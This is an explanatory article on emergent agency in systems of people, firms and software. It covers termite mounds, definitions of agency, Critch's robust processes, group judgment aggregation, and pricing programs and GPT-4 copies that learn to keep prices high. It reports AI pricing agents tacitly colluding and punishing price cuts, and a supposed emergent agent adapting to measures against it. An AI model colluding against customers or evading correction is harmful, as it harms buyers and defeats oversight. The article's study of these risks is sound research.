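# Emergent agency in socio-technical systems: how people, organisations and technologies can together form agents nobody designed

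## What it means for a system to become an agent

Emergent agency is agency that a whole has because of how its parts interact, and that nobody designed. The parts may be insects, people, companies, computer programs or a mixture of them. Biologists and philosophers have long asked when a group acts as a unit. The question has become practical for artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers because companies now run large numbers of AI agents, which interact with people and with one another. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model (a program trained on text to produce text), that takes actions with tools such as a web browser. Whether a group of AI agents is itself an agent is a separate question.

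People often ascribe aims to groups. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that statements such as "the country wants something" or "the company is pursuing a new strategy", though rough, can help predict what happens next. The difficulty is telling when such a statement describes something real about the group and when it is only shorthand for what many individuals are doing. Making that distinction requires a few terms from the study of systems and a definition of "agent" strict enough to exclude some things.

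### Systems, feedback loops and emergence

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines whose behaviour we can explain only by looking at all of them together. The idea comes from research on British coal mining, described in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951). Trist later recalled that small self-managing teams working a new seam had high output and low absenteeism, while conventional faces in the same pit did badly (*The evolution of socio-technical systems*, 1981). This contrast led the researchers to study equipment and work groups as one system.

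The parts of such a system are usually tied together by a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or dampens what began it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the strengthening kind with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading programs reacted to the market, their trades moved the market, and the programs reacted again. Trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same hour the day before. Later studies concluded that the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. A dampening loop is called a control loop when it pushes a system back towards some state after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

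Up to millions of workers build a termite mound, and no worker directs the others. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) investigated how the workers know where to build. They put small groups of termites on a disc of moist clay with loose pellets scattered over it and two clay pillars in the middle. The termites picked up pellets from all over the disc but dropped them mostly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disc. Pillar tips are both high and sharply curved, so the researchers separated the two features by replacing the pillars with a thin wall of even height. In 7 of 11 runs the pellets piled up at the two ends of the wall, where the curvature is greatest, which suggests that height was not the main cue. But curvature didn't account for the pellets along the edge of the disc, which was almost flat.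 The only feature that all the favoured spots shared was fast evaporation.

This is enough to create a self-reinforcing loop. When a termite drops a pellet on a tip, the new tip also dries quickly, so the next termite drops its pellet there too, and a pillar grows. Biologists call this kind of coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy.

Damage to a finished termite mound sets off a control loop. In the field trial *Elimination of Coptotermes lacteus (Froggatt)*, researchers cored holes into mounds and found every hole closed when they returned seven days later. By the end of May, repair had stopped in colonies they had treated with poison bait, so the loop needs enough living workers to run, though not any particular ones. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour* describes repair of *Macrotermes* mounds that restores still air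 and steady humidity and can continue for months or years, far longer than any worker lives.

An emergent property is one that a whole has but none of its parts has alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, though no single termite can. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from accumulation, in which many parts do more of what each does anyway. Emergence is very common, and most emergent properties, such as superconductivity in metals, have nothing to do with agency.

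### From useful prediction to a definition of agency

Most later definitions start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers a person playing chess against a computer. In principle, the player could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but the best chess computers were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player could instead predict it by working out which move would be most rational for something that aimed to win.

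A decade later, Dennett (1981) set this out in *True Believers* as a procedure, which he called the intentional strategy or intentional stance. Someone using it treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on those beliefs. If this procedure reliably predicts the thing's behaviour across many situations, Dennett considers it a genuine believer.

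The procedure seems to apply to too many things. Dennett raised this problem himself with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will not move. Dennett answers that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. Jørgensen and colleagues meet the same problem in mathematical form. Any component of a system counts as a perfect maximiser of a quantity that never changes, and that description, though never false, yields no useful prediction.

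The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection. Martians who could compute the path of every particle in a human body could predict what people do without referring to beliefs and desires, so perhaps agency exists only for observers who know too little. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market is the same each time. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. The reply also bears on groups, since a firm or a colony can carry out the same action through different members.

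Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the condition that explaining a system by its goals should unify behaviours that a mechanical explanation leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sensations. A purely physiological account is unlikely to show what these episodes have in common, but saying that the animal is looking for food does. A thermostat does one thing in one way, so an account of its switch covers everything that a description of its goal would.

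Treating a system as if it had a goal can predict its behaviour even when it is not an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, for example, behaves just as something trying to stop the water would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of choosing actions if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price for profit, for instance, would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

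Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and the floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips the wrong way. If the experimenters change the cheese's usual position to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts to go left. Experimenters can therefore apply the definition by changing what an action leads to, allowing the system time to learn, and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. Watching a system under unchanged conditions can mislead, because the rock and the mouse may both look well suited to an outcome until someone changes the conditions.

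By this test, an installed thermostat is not an agent by itself. If its heater were replaced with a machine that cools the room, it would go on switching as before and make the room even colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it does count as an agent. The same is true of much software that its makers train by trial and reward and then stop updating. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

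Termites raise the same difficulty. A colony closes holes in its nest, but a thermostat also responds to disturbances. A harder test is whether the colony would change its methods if building in fast-drying places no longer protected the nest. Facchini and colleagues did not test this, but their termites piled pellets along the edge of an artificial disc simply because it dried quickly, which suggests a fixed rule. Natural selection could change that rule over many generations, so the colony together with its evolutionary history is a better candidate for agency than the colony at any one time.

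Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a group at IBM Research, took up the causal definition and divided it into three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment. It must have an outcome model, meaning some representation of how actions relate to results. And it must adapt when that relation changes, in a way that keeps up or improves its performance. Each condition comes in grades, as their comparison of familiar systems shows:

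| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None of its own; implicit in the design | None |
| Self-driving car | Acts on an estimate of its own state and its surroundings | Represents what steering and braking will do | Adjusts its driving to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Acts on an estimate of where the object is | Represents how force and motion move the object | Updates its control settings after success or failure |
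| Human | Acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs | Can imagine how things would have gone otherwise | Can examine and revise a way of learning |

Functional agency concerns the choice of means, so a system can have a good deal of it without ever choosing its own goals. This matters for groups because few people would claim that a market or a network reflects on what to want. Miehling and colleagues also argue that a whole made of simple AI agents, people and their environment can have more functional agency than its parts. Their position paper supports this claim with existing research from several fields but does not demonstrate it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) likewise treats agency as a matter of degree, with seven capacities that include planning, learning and autonomy. It allows that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

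These accounts disagree on some cases. Dennett was willing to call a thermostat a very poor sort of believer, Miehling and colleagues do not count it as an agent, and Kenton and colleagues count it as one only together with its makers. The accounts still overlap enough to give a working definition, in which an agent is anything that acts towards some outcome and would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Agency is the degree to which a system is an agent, and it can rise or fall.

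Actor-critic programs, a common type of learning software, show how a whole can meet this definition with respect to a goal that its parts lack. The critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under conditions they specify, the pair can validly be modelled as a single agent that does. Engineers built the pair to seek reward, so its agency is not emergent in the full sense.

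### Processes that run whoever takes part

Some collective behaviour is very hard to stop but still gives little reason to speak of an agent. In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, meaning a process that tends to run its course whichever participants carry out its steps.

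Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agnostic about who leads because whoever is in front picks the route, and different people are in front at different moments. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade the friend alone. Critch thinks some dangers from AI work the same way, so correcting or shutting down a single system or company would not stop the process.

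Critch's main example of a robust process is competitive pressure to produce, which he illustrates with a series of stories about companies that gradually come to run without people. The pressure works the same way whether software replaces the managers or the engineers first, because firms that automate less fall behind in both cases. Critch expects to find a control loop behind this robustness.

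Critch gives an informal account of how such a process could be seen as an agent. Its boundary would have to cut across the boundaries of the "host" agents that carry it, and it would have to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of the hosts. On the walk, for instance, the process includes each person's steps and choice of street, but leaves out most of what that person thinks and does. Critch allows that this view might suggest interesting research, but recommends against it for his own argument because calling these processes agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. He wants people to look for control loops beyond the usual persons, firms and machines, and they can do that without attributing wishes to the loops.

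Neither of Critch's two conditions requires that a process would change course if its actions had different effects, so a process could satisfy both and still fail the test of Kenton and colleagues. The walkers do adapt by going round a blocked street, but each of them already wants dinner, and their individual wants predict the detour just as well as assuming a group mind would.

### A stronger agent, a new agent, or no agent

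Talk of emergent agency often runs together three results that call for different responses.

Sometimes an existing agent gains power but remains the same agent. Suppose most drivers in a city come to rely on one company's navigation app. The company can now send traffic down one street instead of another, although no one planned to give it that ability and its managers may not have sought it.

Sometimes the parts of a system together form a new agent. The system as a whole then acts towards an outcome that may not be the aim of any part, and would find other means if its present ones stopped working. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a large social network, each set to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, that together shift users' political views in a systematic way. To conclude that these programs had formed an agent, we would need evidence beyond the shift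 itself, such as signs that they compensated as a group when something pushed opinion back.

Sometimes a process continues with no agent behind it. In the flash crash, the traders and programs had aims, but the market as a whole was not aiming to crash, and there is no reason to think it would have crashed in some other way if regulators had blocked the first.

These cases call for different responses. Regulators can limit a company that has become too powerful. For an agentless process, it is more useful to change the conditions that sustain it, as a temporary halt in trading did when it interrupted the feedback loop in the 2010 flash crash. A new agent would be the hardest to deal with, because by definition it may adapt to the measures taken against it.

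### Four questions for any case

Applied to a real system, these distinctions come down to four questions.

1. Which loop holds the whole together? Without an identifiable loop, the supposed whole may be a collection of things that happen at the same time. A strengthening loop alone tends to produce a burst, as in 2010, so a whole that lasts normally has a control loop as well.
2. Does it survive the replacement of its members? Mound repair continues after every worker who began it has died. A project that ends when its founder leaves was probably the founder's agency all along.
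3. Does it adapt when the effects of its actions change? This is the test of Kenton and colleagues, and the hardest to carry out, because researchers can seldom change how the world responds to a whole market or industry. They often have to wait for a new law or an accident that does it for them.
4. Does calling it an agent predict more than describing its parts? Dennett's lectern fails here, and so do the people walking to dinner.

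A system that has a control loop and outlasts its members is a robust process. To be an agent, it also needs adaptation and added predictive power. Both come in degrees, so a system will often only partly qualify as an agent.

### What researchers had observed among AI agents

In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues treated emergent agency as one of seven risk factors for systems of many AI agents, and divided it into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. An emergent capability is something the group can do but its members cannot. For example, three programs that respectively plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. An emergent goal is, in Dennett's sense, an aim that is useful for predicting what the group does, whether or not the group is good at achieving it. It may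 be quite reasonable to ascribe the goal of building a mound to a termite colony, but unreasonable to ascribe it to a single termite. A group can have an emergent capability without an emergent goal, or the reverse, so finding that a group of AI agents can do something new is not yet evidence that the group has a goal.

Emergent agency was the only risk in the report for which Hammond and colleagues supplied no case study, and they called discussion of it among advanced AI systems "necessarily quite speculative". They cited a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, nor of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk. Researchers have since begun to look for collective agency with formal measures. *Emergent Coordination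 in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests groups of language-model agents for synergy, meaning information about an outcome that is available only from several members taken together, and adds that more work is needed to establish convincingly when and how such synergy arises.

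## Committees and firms: how a group comes to hold views its members do not

Committees, courts and companies made decisions as single bodies long before anyone connected AI agents to one another, so far more is known about how they do it. A group usually decides what most of its members want, but sometimes it ends up committed to something most of them reject, even though nobody has cheated or reasoned badly.

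### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should build a second factory. They vote on three statements:

- p: demand will rise next year.
- If p then q: if demand rises, the company should build the factory.
- q: the company should build the factory.

Director A accepts all three. Director B also expects demand to rise but thinks the existing factory could cope, so votes against building. Director C agrees that higher demand would call for a new factory but doesn't expect demand to rise, so also votes against building.

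| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three directors vote on p, on "if p then q", and on q, the claim that the firm should build a factory. Each director's votes are consistent, but majorities accept the first two claims and reject the third. If the board wants to be consistent and reasons from its first two votes, it must accept q and build a factory that two of its three directors voted against.

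Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) called it the discursive dilemma and showed that it can arise in any group of three or more people who reason about connected questions.

A group can even commit itself to something that every member rejects. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has two votes out of three, so if the group bases its decision on those votes, it gives up the pay rise.

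The connected questions can come up at different meetings. A political party might promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members oppose those cuts, the party must borrow, break a promise or make the cuts anyway. A firm can get into the same position through years of contracts, budgets and policies.

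### Why a better voting rule does not help

It would be natural to blame majority voting. List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes deeper. No rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it gives no member's views special weight.
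- Systematicity: it treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.
- Collective rationality: the group takes a position on every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

The directors' vote shows why. Exactly two directors support p, two support "if p then q" and two support "not q". A rule that favours no director and no proposition must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. The board would contradict itself by accepting them all, because they are inconsistent. It would also contradict itself by rejecting them all, because a group that takes a position on every question must accept the denial of whatever it rejects. The board would then be denying p, but denying "if p then q" means holding that p is true and q is false.

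A group therefore has to give up at least one condition. The options List and Pettit consider workable differ in whose views the group ends up with.

Members may come to agree enough for the problem to disappear. Suppose an odd number of them can line up in a single order so that, for every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority voting then gives the group the same views as the person in the middle. Or the group may let one person decide. Company directors often have a milder form of this authority, which shareholders can challenge.

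A group can also accept only the propositions that a large majority supports. With k propositions, each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, so with three propositions each needs more than two thirds. At least one member then accepts everything the group accepts, so the group cannot contradict itself. But it will leave many questions open, and List and Pettit expect that most such groups would be unable to get anything done.

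With any of these methods, at least one member holds all the group's views. This may not be true when a group votes only on its premises and accepts whatever follows from them. The employees as a group would then hold a combination of views that none of them holds individually. The method works only if members agree on which propositions are the premises, and they may not, since one person's premise can be another's conclusion. If the directors started from q instead, they would reject the factory and have to give up one of their other majority verdicts.

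An observer therefore cannot work out a rational group's view on a proposition just by asking its members about that proposition. If directors B and C both doubted that demand would rise but agreed that a rise would call for a factory, the vote on q would still be one to two, but the board would reject p and nothing would commit it to building. To know what a board will conclude, an observer needs its members' views on all the connected propositions, as well as its procedure. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes this dependence as holistic. The members' attitudes still determine the group's, though only when taken together, so the theory needs no mysterious group mind.

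### Members who never agreed to form a group

The directors know that they are deciding something together. Philosophers call this a joint intention: each person means to act with the others towards a shared end. *Group Agency*, a 2024 encyclopedia entry by Shussett, reports that most scholars think a group agent needs some group-level intention. List and Pettit depart from this view in their 2011 book, arguing that in certain circumstances a group agent can form without any joint intention. In their account, group agency depends on how the group interacts with its surroundings, not on what it consists of. Its members may not even know of one another, as in a terrorist organisation.

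A joint intention does not always produce a group agent either. Workers on strike and villagers who build something together may share an intention, but List holds that the agency remains with the individuals. The same goes for the friends walking to dinner in Critch's example.

Many firms start with a joint intention and later depend on it very little. The founders set out to build a business together, while a warehouse worker who joins twenty years later may only want the wage. That worker has to fill a role but doesn't have to share the firm's aims, or even know them. A firm could therefore pursue something that nobody in it chose.

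### Routines, targets and profit

Suppose an insurer introduces a second check on large claims to catch fraud. The check takes weeks, and some honest claimants give up. Managers notice only that payouts have fallen, so they extend the check to smaller claims. The check has become a routine, a settled way of doing a recurring job. It survives partly because it discourages honest claimants, which is not why the managers introduced it.

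A target could turn this accident into something more like an aim. If head office tells each branch to keep its average payout below a certain figure, staff will look for ways to do that. If a regulator then banned the second check, branches would still have to meet the target, and might begin to ask for longer forms or more documents. The firm would have found a new way to discourage honest claims, though nobody had decided that it should.

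Competition can favour the same routine without anyone setting a target. Insurers that happen to discourage claims make more profit, so they grow and their rivals copy them. Eventually most of the industry may work this way, even if no manager understands why it pays. But this selection doesn't require any single insurer to adapt. An insurer that had merely inherited the routine might keep it after it stopped being profitable, much as the termites kept building along the edge of an artificial disc. In that case, the firm and the market that selected it would together be a better candidate for agency than the firm alone.

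The insurer is hypothetical, but a real case that List takes from Pettit supports part of the argument. In 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator described it as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. It is hard to imagine that anyone chose this sloppiness, so the case is good evidence that a firm can have a dangerous characteristic that nobody chose. It is not good evidence that a firm can acquire an aim in this way. To call sloppiness an aim, we would want to see the company finding new ways to be careless after someone had closed off the old ones, and nothing in the case suggests that.

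### Firms compared with AI systems

List is interested in the ferry case mainly for its legal aftermath. Despite long proceedings, the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and it did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent. He calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and expects AI systems to create more. For example, a self-driving car might kill someone even though its makers, owner and regulators had all been careful.

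List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has other states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks that well-organised firms and sophisticated AI systems can both meet this definition. A group agent is then a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in.

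List acknowledges that the parallel between firms and AI systems has limits. A firm consists of people and cannot act unless some of them do. People usually design and start an AI system, but it may then need little from them, so AI systems could become more autonomous than any firm.

Being an agent is not enough to make a firm or an AI system responsible. A dog is an agent, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. List sets three conditions: the agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information it needs to judge its choices, and have control over those choices. Some companies meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments, which allow outsiders to challenge a decision with reasons. He proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have such structures.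 Autonomous AI systems in these settings would have to satisfy the same conditions, or legal representatives would have to take full responsibility.

Under either arrangement, managers, owners and designers would still be responsible for what they carried out, authorised or designed. But their shares of the responsibility may not add up to the whole. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the law is therefore right to recognise the civil and even criminal liability of companies.

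Critics have attacked both the proposal for AI and the theory of groups behind it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. The philosopher Carol Rovane, as Shussett summarises her view, thinks that a true group agent must be able to criticise its own reasoning. We hold agents responsible because we can ask them why they acted, and in her view List and Pettit's account doesn't guarantee this. A board that mechanically drew conclusions from its votes would be consistent, but it might still be unable to reconsider its premises when someone challenged them.

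List separates rights that protect a being for its own sake from rights that a society grants because they are useful. A university may own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it to teach and do research, not because the university matters in itself. He would allow firms and AI systems only the second kind, and only where granting them serves people or other beings that do matter in themselves. Stronger rights would require at least the potential for conscious experience. In 2021 he saw no good reason to think that firms or the AI systems of the time had this potential, though he found a conscious AI system easier to imagine than a conscious company.

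### Individuals acting under rules

Many philosophers doubt that group agents exist. To say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits may just be a short way of saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, John Searle rejected the idea that a shared intention belongs to an entity above the individuals. Seumas Miller, whom Shussett discusses, explains joint action entirely through individuals, who each act in the true belief that together they will achieve an end that each of them has. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) draws on evolutionary anthropology to present a similar account as an alternative to the theory of group agents.

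The discursive dilemma does not refute these accounts. An individualist can say that three directors accepted a procedure, voted, and kept to the result, and that these individual actions fully explain the decision about the factory.

List replies that social scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as agents. He argues that if an explanation cannot do without some property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real, which is also why we believe in gravity. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational agent better than any human does. The argument requires that social scientists could not explain this behaviour without treating firms as agents, and current practice does not show this, because economists might treat them that way only for convenience.

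An insurer might replace all its managers and clerks over twenty years and still treat its customers the same way. If "the company wants to keep payouts low" only summarised what its current employees want, we would expect the company's behaviour to change as they left. The phrase is useful because it refers to the roles, targets and rules that outlast those employees and that each newcomer takes on.

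An individualist can accept most of this and say that new people are following old rules. Turnover alone therefore shows that the current members' wishes are not enough to explain what a firm does, but not that the firm is an agent. The two accounts differ in what they can predict when the rules change. If a regulator forbids a routine and the firm soon achieves the same result another way, the old rules no longer predict its behaviour, but its aim still does. An individualist could also explain the new method, but only by working out afresh what each employee stood to gain.

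### The firm as an agent

Most firms clearly have a control loop, the subject of one of the four questions. They compare their income with a budget and cut costs or look for new customers when it falls short. A committee that meets once has a procedure but no loop. Firms also commonly survive the replacement of their members. According to Shussett, List and Pettit's 2011 book uses this persistence to distinguish groups from mere collections, which become different collections whenever their membership changes.

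Firms adapt to preserve some outcomes but not others. They often drop products, suppliers and prices that stop earning money, so the case for profit as a real aim is strong. To test whether a firm also aims to discourage honest claims, someone would have to block the routine that discourages them and see whether another with the same effect replaced it.

How useful it is to call a group an agent varies in the same way. Knowing that a company seeks profit helps an observer who has never met its staff predict how it will respond to a new tax. In the case of the three directors and their factory, the votes and the procedure are already enough to predict the decision, so calling the board an agent adds nothing.

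A large firm is thus an agent distinct from its members, but it is only partly emergent, because founders and lawmakers designed it to act as a unit. The discursive dilemma proves that its particular views can emerge without design. It is plausible that its aims can too, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

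## Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

Two rival shops may each let a program set their prices, with the sole instruction to earn as much as possible. If both programs settle on high prices, customers pay as though the owners had formed a cartel, even if the owners have never spoken. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each has reason to expect that rivals would respond to a price cut by cutting theirs. A pair of pricing programs is convenient for studying emergent agency because researchers can interfere with it and rerun it, which they cannot do with an insurer.

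### How a Q-learning program sets a price

Q-learning is a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the situation is the pair of prices that two rival programs charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so each table has 3,375 cells.

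In every period the program does the following:

1. It finds the row for the last pair of prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information. Random choices dominate at first and gradually die out.
3. It records its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update rule is:

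new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the price charged, π the profit earned and s′ the resulting situation. The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next period counts compared with this one.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old Q-value is 100. The program earns 6, and the highest Q-value in the next row is 110. The new Q-value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 110), or about 101.6.

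The last term makes collusion possible. Undercutting a rival brings a high profit today, but if the rival usually responds by cutting its own price, the next row contains low values, which lower the Q-value of undercutting. The program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without any instruction about its rival.

### The simulated market and the forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a market where their products differed slightly but cost the same to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price for a single period, was about 1.5 times cost. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.9 times cost. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated learning as complete once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

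They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each firm would earn $100,000 a year under competition and $150,000 under monopoly, and actually earns $140,000, the index is $40,000 ÷ $50,000, or 80%. 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion.

Across the settings they tried, the index averaged between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the experiment they examined most closely, which also served as the starting point for several variations:

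| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms, large random swings in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

In early laboratory experiments, people acting as sellers often colluded tacitly in markets with two sellers, rarely in those with three and almost never in those with four. Later experiments had less clear results.

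To find out what held prices up, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both programs then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases prices returned to their original levels after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%.

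### Strategy or failure to learn

High prices alone do not prove collusion. A program that explores too little may never learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues take this objection seriously because of a 2008 study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs without memory, which could not punish a rival, restricted output even more than programs with memory, so the restriction looks more like bad learning than strategy.

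In the pricing market, removing the means of punishment had the opposite effect. Programs without memory gained only slightly more than the small amount that rounding prices to a fixed list can produce. Programs that gave the future little weight also priced almost competitively, with an index of 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. The index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the researchers attributed to a side effect on learning. Poor learning therefore has some influence on prices, but it cannot account for an index of 85%.

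The learned strategies were also hard to improve on. In about half the sessions, each program was playing the best possible response to the other, and on average a program made only 0.2% less profit than it could have. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, but a simple drift back to the earlier prices would not explain it.

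A better objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices begin to rise well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. However, what a program learns with one rival is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

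### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show that real sellers end up in this position. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how adopting the software affected the stations' profit margins.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, or when, so they looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as the number of price changes per day. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that they mark adoption. But some stations may have changed how they set prices for another reason, and others may have adopted the software without a visible break.

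Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that makes a station more likely to adopt but does not depend on conditions in its local market. This works only if the headquarters' decision affects a station's margin only through the station's own adoption. If a brand introduced a tougher pricing policy along with the software, the estimate would combine the effects of both.

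In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In their 2020 working paper, they found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change where one station had adopted the software but rose 28% where both had. If the software had simply judged demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that the gain came from how the two stations' prices interacted.

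It is less clear how the programs interacted. They may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, but prices and margins alone cannot show whether they did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary that shares the study's title and two of its authors, describes another route, in which competitors buy the same software and coordinate through its supplier.

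### Language models as pricing agents

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. In each of 300 periods, each copy received its unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history and its own earlier notes. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, price wars or that the competitor was also a program.

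The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other included the point that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first, with profits close to a monopoly's. A seller could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects prices.

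To test whether the models' notes helped cause the high prices, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. So notes about avoiding price wars help keep prices up, though the effect of one sentence is small.

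The evidence of punishment is weaker for language models than for Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, whereas Fish and colleagues measured how closely each model's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the first instructions, a rival's cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next period. Under the second, the associated cut was 0.02, barely distinguishable from zero. Following a rival's price may also not be punishment, since a model might simply use that price to estimate what customers will pay.

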